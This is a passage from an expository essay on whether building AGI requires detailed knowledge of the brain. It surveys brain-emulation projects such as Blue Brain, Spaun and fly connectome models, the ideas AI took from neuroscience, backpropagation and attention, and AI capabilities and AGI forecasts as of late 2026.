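A commenter proposed avoiding the problem by filming a mouse's every movement, recording everything it senses, and training an artificial network to behave the same way, much as surrogate models are trained to imitate a single neuron. The network might imitate the mouse convincingly, but it would be poor evidence about which details of the mouse's brain matter.

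### Blue Brain and the forecast of a simulated human brain

The best-known attempt to simulate a brain from its cells up is the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005. In 2015, Markram and more than 80 colleagues published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a two-week-old rat. It contained about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, with branching dendrites and many kinds of ion channel, and about 37 million synapses.

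Nobody had mapped the synapses in that piece of cortex. The researchers measured a sample of neurons, filled the simulated volume with copies of them, and used software to place synapses where one neuron's axon passed close to another's dendrite. They then removed synapses until the synapse counts matched those in real tissue.

The simulation reproduced the results of several experiments without further adjustment. Some of its neurons fired in step with their neighbours while others fired more independently, as in living cortex. Changing the calcium level switched the whole simulation between synchronised bursts and irregular activity.

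The Blue Brain simulation performed no cognitive task, but a real piece of cortex that small wouldn't either, because it has no senses and no muscles to control. The simulated synapses also reflected general statistics rather than anything a rat had learned, and no learning took place during the simulation. Blue Brain therefore doesn't show whether intelligence needs ion channels.

In 2009 Markram told a conference audience that people could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Related goals became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow aims. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and Markram lost control of the project. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, software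 and shared computing services, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals proved harder to reach than expected.

### Spaun: simple neurons that perform tasks

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues took almost the opposite approach in 2012 with Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simple integrate-and-fire neurons. Spaun received images of numbers and symbols and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, recalling lists, counting, and completing patterns like those in intelligence tests.

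The designers decided what each part of the model should compute and then calculated connections that would make its neurons compute it. Suppose a group of neurons represents a quantity x, and neuron i fires at a rate aᵢ(x). To pass some function f(x) on to the next group, the designers look for numbers dᵢ such that

Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ ≈ f(x)

over the whole range of x. If the neurons respond to x in sufficiently varied ways, standard statistical methods can find a good set of dᵢ, and these determine the strengths of the synapses.

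Spaun remembered the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, as people do. But its designers built in most of its skills, and it couldn't learn a new task on its own. It is evidence that simple spiking neurons can carry out varied mental operations once someone has worked out what those operations are.

In 2016, Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo tested the importance of biological detail more directly by replacing some of Spaun's simple neurons with detailed ones that had dendrites and ion channels. The model recognised digits, recalled lists and counted about as well as before, so it did not need the extra detail for these tasks. This is not very surprising, because the designers had built Spaun to work without it. The detailed version did let them simulate the effects of a poison that blocks sodium channels, which they could not do with the simple neurons because those had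 no channels. Researchers studying drugs may therefore need details that AGI developers can leave out.

### Wiring plus training in the fly's eye

Neither Blue Brain nor Spaun had a connectome to work from, but researchers who study fruit flies now do. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built the model of motion vision that Turaga described. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The strength of each connection is

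w = s × α × n

where n is the number of synapses in the connectome, s is +1 for an excitatory connection and −1 for an inhibitory one, and α is the strength of a single synapse. A connectome doesn't reveal α, or how quickly each neuron responds. But the model assumes that neurons of the same type share these properties, which leaves just 734 unknown numbers.

The researchers set these numbers by backpropagation, training the network to estimate how each part of the scene was moving in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings from flies. They trained 50 versions of the network from different starting points.

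They then compared the models' predictions with published recordings. Biologists knew for 32 cell types whether the cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer, and the median prediction across the group of models was right for all 32. The single model that performed best on the training task was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of cells, T4 and T5, are the fly's motion detectors. One prediction about responses to brief flashes was clearly wrong, because the voltage of a cell type called Tm4 rose in the models when it should have fallen.

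Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring and random values for the unknown numbers, the network still predicted most responses to brightness but did badly on the direction of motion. Training wasn't enough when the network included only which types of cell connect to which. The predictions were also poor when the researchers merged the 64 types into three groups: excitatory, inhibitory and mixed.

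Even with the full wiring, training did not always give the simulated T4c cells the same preference. Real T4c cells respond to upward motion. The simulated cells did too in some trained versions, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the versions whose cells preferred downward motion did less than half a per cent worse than those whose cells preferred upward motion. An engineer who wants a motion detector could use any of these versions, but a biologist who wants to know how flies see needs to tell them apart.

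### One kind of neuron for the whole fly brain

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain without any training. The simulated neurons are integrate-and-fire units, identical except for their connections and whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The only number the researchers had to choose was the effect of one synapse. With the value they chose, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a spike to it at once.

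They tested the model mainly on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats. In every run, switching on the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs.

The model also made two new predictions about a little-understood class of taste neurons. Biologists had thought these neurons attract flies to slightly salty food, but in the model they suppressed feeding, though not completely if the sugar signal was strong. The researchers then used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, and both predictions were correct.

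Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 per cent were right. This figure is a little inflated because the largest test was easy to score well on. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time to see whether the fly would extend its proboscis, and only 14 had any effect. Predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87 per cent accurate, compared with the model's 95 per cent. More impressively, 10 of the 11 types that the model predicted would trigger extension did so. Without this test, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84 per cent.

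The failures had recognisable causes. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting them does nothing. In a real brain many neurons are always active, and a cell can make others fire by inhibiting the neurons that suppress them. The model was wrong about one cell type that works this way. It was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that cells need to make certain neuromodulators, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced, which suggests that Usnea acts through neuromodulators.

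### Putting the connectome in a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company Shiu had joined, publicised as an uploaded animal a simulated fly that ran this brain model inside a virtual body. A moving body can be very misleading evidence, because software between the brain and the legs may be producing the movement. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which other researchers connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly.

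Minnick and colleagues therefore did not train any part of their model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the brain and nerve cord of one fly, kept all of Shiu and colleagues' settings, and used fixed, hand-written rules to link the network to a virtual body. The simulated fly had to find sources of odour behind walls.

| Version of the fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 |
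| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 5.8 |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.5 |
| Random walk | 2.2 |

*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in fly larvae, the number and strength of connections determine the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go.

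However, the connectome contributed little to the navigation. The hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right to calculate which way to turn. It took a single number from the network, which determined whether the fly should approach or avoid the odour. In a smaller test, the researchers fixed this number at a suitable value. The fly with no mushroom body then found every source and the rewired fly found most of them, so steering in that test required only roughly a constant from the wiring.

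In tests without the body, the researchers also checked 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew. Seven behaved as expected. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the synapses onto its target. One failure involved the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. That neuron connects to its motor neuron partly through an electrical synapse, a direct link between cells that the connectome doesn't record. The signal got through once the researchers added the link by hand.

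The most serious problem was with smell. An odour normally activates 5 to 10 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells, but in the model it activated 68 per cent, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. The simulated fly could learn to avoid an odour, but it learned just as well when the punishment came without the odour. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value fixed this. So even if most details in a synapse-level map are right, one wrong number can ruin an ability such as learning what caused what.

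### Filling the gaps with recordings

Recording living neurons might supply the missing numbers, but nobody can record every neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings are enough. They used a simulated network, the "teacher", in place of a real brain. They gave a second network, the "student", the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its neurons, and trained it to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons.

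The wiring alone often did not determine what the student would do. But after training on recordings from a small number of neurons, the student could predict the activity of the others well above chance, which a student that didn't know the wiring could not do. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. Dimensionality is the number of independent quantities that describe what all the neurons are doing together. A fly's sense of direction, for instance, involves many neurons, but together they mostly track a single angle.

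This is encouraging for emulating larger brains, if their activity has few dimensions. But the student network in these experiments lacked only the properties of single neurons. Signals outside the wiring diagram, like the drifting chemicals Randi and colleagues found in worms, could make emulation harder.

### Mice, people and the cost of a copy

In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million synapses. Researchers had also recorded about 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched videos. Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on recordings like these, without using the wiring, and it predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images absent from its training data. The wiring may be useful in other ways. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*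 describes networks that started with connections from the MICrONS map and beat ordinary networks on decision-making tasks, though engineers can also find better starting weights by other means.

Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, they filled in the connections from statistics. Like Blue Brain, the simulation performed no task. It mainly showed that computers can now run a model of this size.

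Mapping is still very expensive. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people correct the software's mistakes in tracing those neurons would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At that price, correcting a map of a human brain would cost about $9 trillion to $26 trillion. Emulating a human brain therefore depends on AI making almost all of these corrections, and AI is getting much better at it.

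Schons guesses that a convincing mouse brain model might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, but thinks the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human model could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly puts human emulation a few decades away. Neither assessment is fully independent, because Schons led the State of Brain Emulation Report and someone at the Allen Institute co-wrote it. People in a field are usually too optimistic about it, as Markram was, so these dates are probably on the early side unless funding grows or AI speeds up the laboratory work. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

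Most emulations so far also keep their synapses fixed. A human emulation like this would at best resemble the amnesic patient Henry Molaison, who could think but not form lasting memories. To emulate lasting memory, modellers need to know how synapses change over hours and days. This is hard to measure because the microscopes with enough resolution to map synapses destroy the tissue. AGI could easily be built some other way first.

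### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried to find out whether neuroscientists would understand a system if they had its complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings. They applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early Apple and Atari machines. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, traced its wires and simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as three behaviours of the chip.

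They began by disabling one transistor at a time. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. The rest stopped one or two of the games. These transistors do basic jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that are essential in some games and not in others, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game.

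Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but they had no direct role in producing the picture. Averaging the activity of whole regions revealed rhythms that resembled brain waves. Sorting transistors by their connections put them into groups without revealing what the groups did. A search for patterns shared by many transistors did better, finding the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. But none of the methods uncovered the basic design that students learn, in which one part decodes instructions, another does arithmetic, and small stores called registers hold the numbers.

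Critics object that a brain is very different from a chip. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, and the games were stored in separate memory, whereas much of what a brain knows is in its own wiring. Most brains can also lose a single neuron with no noticeable effect. Critics also consider the three games a poor set of experiments, because a good neuroscientist would vary the task systematically. For example, one who suspected that the chip could add would give it pairs of numbers and look for the sums.

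The last objection is the best one, but it also supports Jonas and Kording's main point. They accept that brains and chips differ, but argue that methods for understanding brains should work on a simpler system with perfect data. The methods did badly because they involved searching for patterns without a theory of what the system was for. Orville Wright similarly thought people could learn little from birds until they knew how flight worked.

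The enthusiasts' simulation runs the games correctly. They copied the chip's wiring without programming in anything about registers or Donkey Kong, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom hope to do with a brain. This worked because every transistor is a switch that follows a known rule, and almost everything that matters passes through the wires. Most people who play these old games today use a different kind of emulator, which ignores the transistors, carries out each of the chip's instructions, and runs far faster. Programmers could write it because the manufacturer had published a manual explaining what every instruction does, but nobody has an equivalent manual for the cortex.

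## What AI took from neuroscience, and what it has achieved without the rest

AI researchers have taken ideas from neuroscience since 1943, without ever having a full account of how the cortex works. We can check how much biological detail they took with each idea.

### Switches that learn

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is active. With two excitatory inputs, the switch computes "and" if the threshold is 2 and "or" if it is 1. Networks of these switches can compute any formula in elementary logic.

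McCulloch and Pitts knew that real neurons were more complicated than their model units. So did John von Neumann, who used those units in his 1945 design for a computer and noted that he was ignoring details such as how a neuron adds up inputs over time.

The connections in these networks were fixed. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another. Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, introduced the perceptron in 1958, an artificial neuron that learns from its mistakes. In its usual modern form, the rule is

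w ← w + η(t − y)x

where x is an input, y is the unit's answer and t is the correct one, both 0 or 1. If the unit wrongly stays silent, the weights of its active inputs go up. If it wrongly fires, they go down. Physiologists did not report a lasting increase in the strength of synapses in a mammal's brain until 1973, so the early designers of learning machines were working from a hypothesis about synapses, with no measurements to copy.

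### From the cat's visual cortex to image recognition

AI's most detailed successful borrowing from neuroscience began with David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while cells they called complex responded to the same angle anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell collects signals from several simple ones.

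In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network, the neocognitron, with alternating layers of the two types. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network by backpropagation in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Engineers call its descendants convolutional networks. One layer slides a small grid of weights w across the image x,

s(i, j) = σ(Σ w(u, v) x(i + u, j + v) + b),

and the next often keeps only the largest s in each neighbourhood, so that a feature still counts if it moves slightly. A five-by-five grid has 25 weights however large the image is. With separate weights at each of 10,000 positions, it would have 250,000. Brains have no obvious way to share weights like this, because cells in different places have their own synapses.

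*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces another operation in these networks, divisive normalisation, to recordings from single cells. This operation scales down a unit's output when its neighbours are active. The network that made deep learning famous in 2012 used a version of it, but researchers at Oxford found two years later that it didn't help their deeper network.

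In 2020 researchers at Google dropped convolution as well. They cut images into patches and gave them to a transformer, the architecture behind language models. The transformer did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million photographs, but better after training on 300 million. Convolution, which drew on Hubel and Wiesel's discovery, had evidently reduced the training data needed by a lot, but a network could recognise objects without it. Engineers also didn't need to know how the wiring of the cortex gives simple cells their preferred angles, which neuroscientists still debate.

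### Checking the claim that neuroscience mattered

Hassabis and colleagues argue that AI researchers kept borrowing from neuroscience, often without acknowledgement. They all worked at DeepMind, and several of their examples are DeepMind systems. One, from 2015, learned to play Atari games using experience replay. It stored past moments of play and learned from them again later, in shuffled order. Replay made better use of the data and stopped runs of similar moments from destabilising what the system had learned.

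They write that experience replay was "directly inspired" by theories of memory in which the hippocampus records an event quickly and replays it during rest, so that the cortex can learn it gradually. But Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay, under that name, in 1992, arguing that using an experience once and throwing it away was wasteful. The best-known recordings of hippocampal replay in sleeping rats came out in 1994, and the best-known version of the theory in 1995. The designers of the Atari program cited both Lin and the theory, so neuroscience may have encouraged them to use the method, but it wasn't the method's original source.

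Hassabis and colleagues give several other examples:

| Technique | What it does | Biological idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Neurons fire partly at random |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Makes weights that mattered for an old task harder to change | Some synapses become more stable after learning |
| Differentiable neural computer | Gives a network a separate memory to read and write | Working memory has a controller and separate stores |
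| Glimpse networks | Look at one part of an image at a time | Visual attention moves from place to place |

Elastic weight consolidation draws on the finest biological detail in the table, since it came partly from images of single synapses. Yet all of that detail reduces to one extra term in the loss:

L = L(new task) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, and Fᵢ measures how important the weight was for that task. The term pulls each weight back toward its old value, most strongly for the most important weights. Developers of language models more often limit forgetting by mixing older material into the new training data, a method that doesn't rely on a theory of synapses.

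Dropout had more than one inspiration. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the work on it, has also credited the way banks move tellers around to make fraud harder, and he and his colleagues compared dropout to the role of sex in evolution. Because the idea had several possible sources, someone would probably have thought of it without neuroscience.

Overall, the examples support the weaker claim that neuroscience was useful. Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow the brain's goals and algorithms, the top two of Marr's levels of analysis, rather than copy its circuits. They consider the physical mechanisms "less relevant" and explicitly contrast their approach with Blue Brain's.

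Their prediction that neuroscience would become "increasingly indispensable" to AI has been less accurate. Researchers at Google released the transformer five weeks before the article appeared, and most progress since then has come from making transformers larger and training them in new ways.

### An algorithm that explained a brain signal

Ideas also went from AI to neuroscience. In the early 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were trying to explain experiments on animal learning. Suppose a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell. It will start to respond to the light, although the light has never come with food. Sutton and Barto's explanation was that animals learn from changes in their own predictions and don't have to wait for the reward itself. Sutton developed this into temporal-difference learning, which uses the error

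δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward received, V is the predicted future reward and γ discounts rewards that come later. The learner then moves V(now) a little way in the direction of δ.

Wolfram Schultz was meanwhile recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal such as a light. Take γ as 1 and the juice as worth 1. The formula gives these errors:

- Before learning, nothing predicts the juice, so δ is 1 when it arrives.
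- After learning, the light raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. It is 0 at the juice, because 1 − 1 = 0.
- If the juice then fails to come, δ is −1 at the moment it was due.

The neurons behaved in the same way. They first fired in response to the juice and later to the light, and they fired less than usual when expected juice didn't arrive. In the mid-1990s Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski recognised the pattern as the error from Sutton's algorithm. Some neuroscientists now dispute this account of dopamine, but it remains the most influential one.

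The biological input to temporal-difference learning was the behaviour of whole animals, not neurons. Hassabis and colleagues would count the dopamine result as validation, the second benefit they expect from neuroscience. Finding an algorithm in the brain gives engineers more reason to keep working on it. That is a fair point, but by 1995 a program using temporal-difference learning was already playing backgammon at close to the level of the best human players.

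### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Today's language models depend on backpropagation, and nobody knows whether brains do anything similar. To see why neuroscientists doubt it, consider how the procedure assigns blame to a unit i in the middle of a network:

eᵢ = σ′(zᵢ) Σ wⱼᵢ eⱼ

The error eᵢ is σ′(zᵢ) times the sum of the errors of the units j that unit i feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection from i to j. The factor σ′(zᵢ) is how sensitive unit i's output is to its input. If σ′(zᵢ) is 1, and unit i feeds two units with errors 0.3 and 0.1 through connections with weights 2 and −1, then eᵢ is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

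A computer can read the same weight in both directions, but a synapse carries spikes only one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backwards with matching strengths. It would also have to keep the errors, which can be positive or negative, separate from the signals its neurons are already sending.

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that a network can learn even when its backward connections don't match its forward ones. They sent errors back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adjusted until the random feedback became useful. This method, called feedback alignment, worked on handwritten digits but did badly on large collections of photographs. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues nearly matched backpropagation's performance on photographs by training the backward weights to match the forward ones.

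In predictive coding, another proposal, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and special neurons signal the mismatch. The network settles into a state that minimises the mismatch, and then each synapse changes according to the activity of the cells it joins. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that these changes can approximate those of backpropagation. In a related method, equilibrium propagation, the network settles twice, once freely and once with its output nudged towards the right answer, and learns from the difference between the two states. By contrast, in the dendritic theories that Hu and colleagues describe, the apical dendrite receives the feedback.

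Some evidence suggests that neurons receive individual learning signals of the kind these theories need. In 2023 Valerio Francioni and colleagues described mice that had learned to control a display with a few of their neurons. Activity in some of these neurons helped the mouse and activity in others hindered it, and the signals in the dendrites of the two groups differed. A single signal broadcast to every cell, such as a burst of dopamine, would not easily explain this difference. But nobody has yet traced an error signal back through several layers of a living cortex and observed it changing synapses.

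Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation in the 1980s, wrote in 2022 that there was no convincing evidence that the cortex uses it. He has since suggested that it may be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Patel and colleagues describe how even some designers of brain-like chips train a spiking network on an ordinary computer, using an approximation to backpropagation, and then copy the weights onto the chip.

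Whether brains approximate backpropagation matters less to AGI than it might seem, because engineers have made much progress with backpropagation without knowing whether the brain uses it. If the brain learns in some other way, that progress did not require the brain's learning rule.

### Attention and the next word

A transformer turns each fragment of text into lists of numbers, including a query q, a key k and a value v. To process one fragment, it compares that fragment's query with the keys of the fragments so far and gives fragment j the weight

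aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the lists. It then adds up the values in proportion to these weights. With just two fragments whose scores q·k/√d are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

Engineers call this "attention", and Hassabis and colleagues link earlier versions of it to research on vision. But Dzmitry Bahdanau, who introduced it to machine translation in 2014, has recalled being inspired by how his eyes moved back and forth between two texts during translation exercises at school.

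A transformer keeps separate keys and values for everything in its context, which can be a whole book, so it is hard to see how a brain would do the same thing. In one theory the hippocampus does it, and in another neurons and astrocytes do it together. Both theories show that brain tissue might be able to do something similar, but not that it does.

Engineers found many other parts of the design by trial and error. In 2020, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tested new nonlinear functions that many language models now use. He offered no explanation of why they worked and credited "divine benevolence".

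The training goal has no settled biological counterpart either. A language model is trained to reduce its loss, which for each fragment is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of a half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a quarter gives 2 bits. Human brains also anticipate words, since an unexpected word produces a distinctive electrical response about 400 milliseconds later. But this doesn't show that children learn language mainly by predicting the next word. They also get feedback in other ways, such as asking for something and finding out whether anyone understood.

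### The bitter lesson

Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computers became cheaper. Sutton added that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity.

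Sutton's lesson is mostly about human expertise, such as a grandmaster's ideas about chess. It applies to neuroscience only by extension, and some of the general methods Sutton praises began as ideas about brains and animals. But it fits the history of convolution, which helped most when data were scarce.

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes a hard reading of the bitter lesson, that scale is all you need, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Rogers objects that language models don't fit either reading neatly, because their training data are full of human knowledge. Sutton himself said in 2025 that they are "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". A program can generate endless games of Go, but it can't generate true facts about the world in the same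 way, and Rogers concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable for language.

Rogers is right that computation alone doesn't explain the success of language models. But the knowledge in their data covers everything people write about, from history to cookery. Very little of it describes how brains work, and the engineers didn't use that part to design the network. Rogers's objection also applies less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so a model can learn from its own attempts.

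### What these systems can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the AI is predicted to complete half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours by November 2026 for public models, on tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

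The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the newest estimate of 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

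AI's time horizons on real work may be much shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

Progress is easier to see in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, had forecast a score of 32 per cent by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

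AI has also gone beyond problems with known answers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI helped produce the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. A 16-year-old working from her laptop produced some smaller results. People still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

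Performance on ordinary paid work is lower but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index came out in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

Engineers built these systems before anyone had explained the cortex's microcircuits. This refutes the claim, including Allen and Greaves's version in their complexity brake, that proving theorems and writing software require that explanation first. It is much better evidence than the precedent of flight, because these abilities are cognitive. The brain's dendrites, neuromodulators and detailed wiring are functionally incidental to them, at least at the level these systems have reached.

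The same may not be true of every human ability. Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professionals on most of the freelance projects. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's tests of models on tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new tests for AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

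### Is this AGI?

People who agree on these facts disagree about whether they amount to AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, calling the model "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means far better than people at some tasks and oddly poor at others. Such a system comes close to AGI if the definition averages across abilities, but not if it requires every ability to reach a human level.

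Google DeepMind's founders think AGI is close but not here. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis now expects it within two to three years. He defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an Einstein Test, in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

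Shane Legg, another of the founders, uses a lower bar. His "minimal AGI" is an agent that can do the sorts of cognitive tasks people can typically do, which need not include discovering general relativity. The news site Digg reported in November 2026 that he gave this a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, and called the estimate provisional. The two forecasts are compatible because Legg's milestone should come first.

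Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI, which is a reason for caution. But Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while forecasters with good records in geopolitics had been much too pessimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same proportion, AGI could take up to nine years, though an 18-month record is weak evidence for extrapolating that far.

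### Learning from what brains produced

Someone who thinks the brain's details matter can reply that engineers did copy the brain, only indirectly. People wrote nearly all the text that language models first learned from. Training a network to predict that text is a bit like training a surrogate model to reproduce a neuron's output, except that the output comes from a whole civilisation. Perhaps the models can reason only because the text already contained so much human reasoning.

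There is a lot of truth in this, but it doesn't show that AGI requires detailed neuroscience. The text contains the results of thinking and often the steps, but almost nothing about the ion channels or synapses involved. If a network of much simpler units can learn a skill from the text, the skill doesn't require those details. The engineers needed human knowledge, which they could download, but they didn't need an explanation of the brain that produced it.

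People also learn from what others have produced. A mathematician who grew up without language, teachers or books would not have proved anything about prime numbers. So a machine's dependence on human work doesn't by itself show that its intelligence is borrowed, unless human intelligence is borrowed too.

A more careful version of the reply is that brains built up language and mathematics without an older civilisation to copy, and that the details of the brain may have been necessary for that. When Nicaragua brought deaf children together in new schools in the late 1970s, those who had no shared language created one within a few years, and younger pupils made its grammar richer. No language model has done anything comparable from nothing.

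Machines have learned without human examples in some narrow fields. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and played against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That earlier version had begun by studying human games, so learning from people was unnecessary in this case. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which let the program play millions of games without any human judgement.

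Hassabis's Einstein Test would be stronger evidence, because the system would have to go beyond everything in its data on a question that people found extremely hard. But it wouldn't fully answer the careful version of the reply, since a machine that passed would have learned from Newton and Maxwell, as Einstein did. Starting with no human knowledge is much harder than building an AGI, and engineers have no practical reason to attempt it.

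## Whether trained networks come to resemble brains

Neuroscientists who look inside networks that can recognise objects or speech often find units that respond much like neurons in an animal's brain, even though engineers usually judge such networks only by how well they do their task.

The networks have no dendrites, spikes or neuromodulators, and nobody trained them to imitate a brain. If they still develop a brain's response patterns, the patterns probably come from the task they share with the brain. The biological details the networks lack would then be incidental to producing those patterns.

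### How to compare a network with a brain

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers test whether a mixture of units can predict one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Show the same pictures, sentences or sounds to the network and to an animal or person, and record how both respond.
2. For each recorded neuron, or each small region in a brain scan, use some of the stimuli to find the weighted sum of network units that best matches its responses.
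3. Use that sum to predict the responses to the remaining stimuli.
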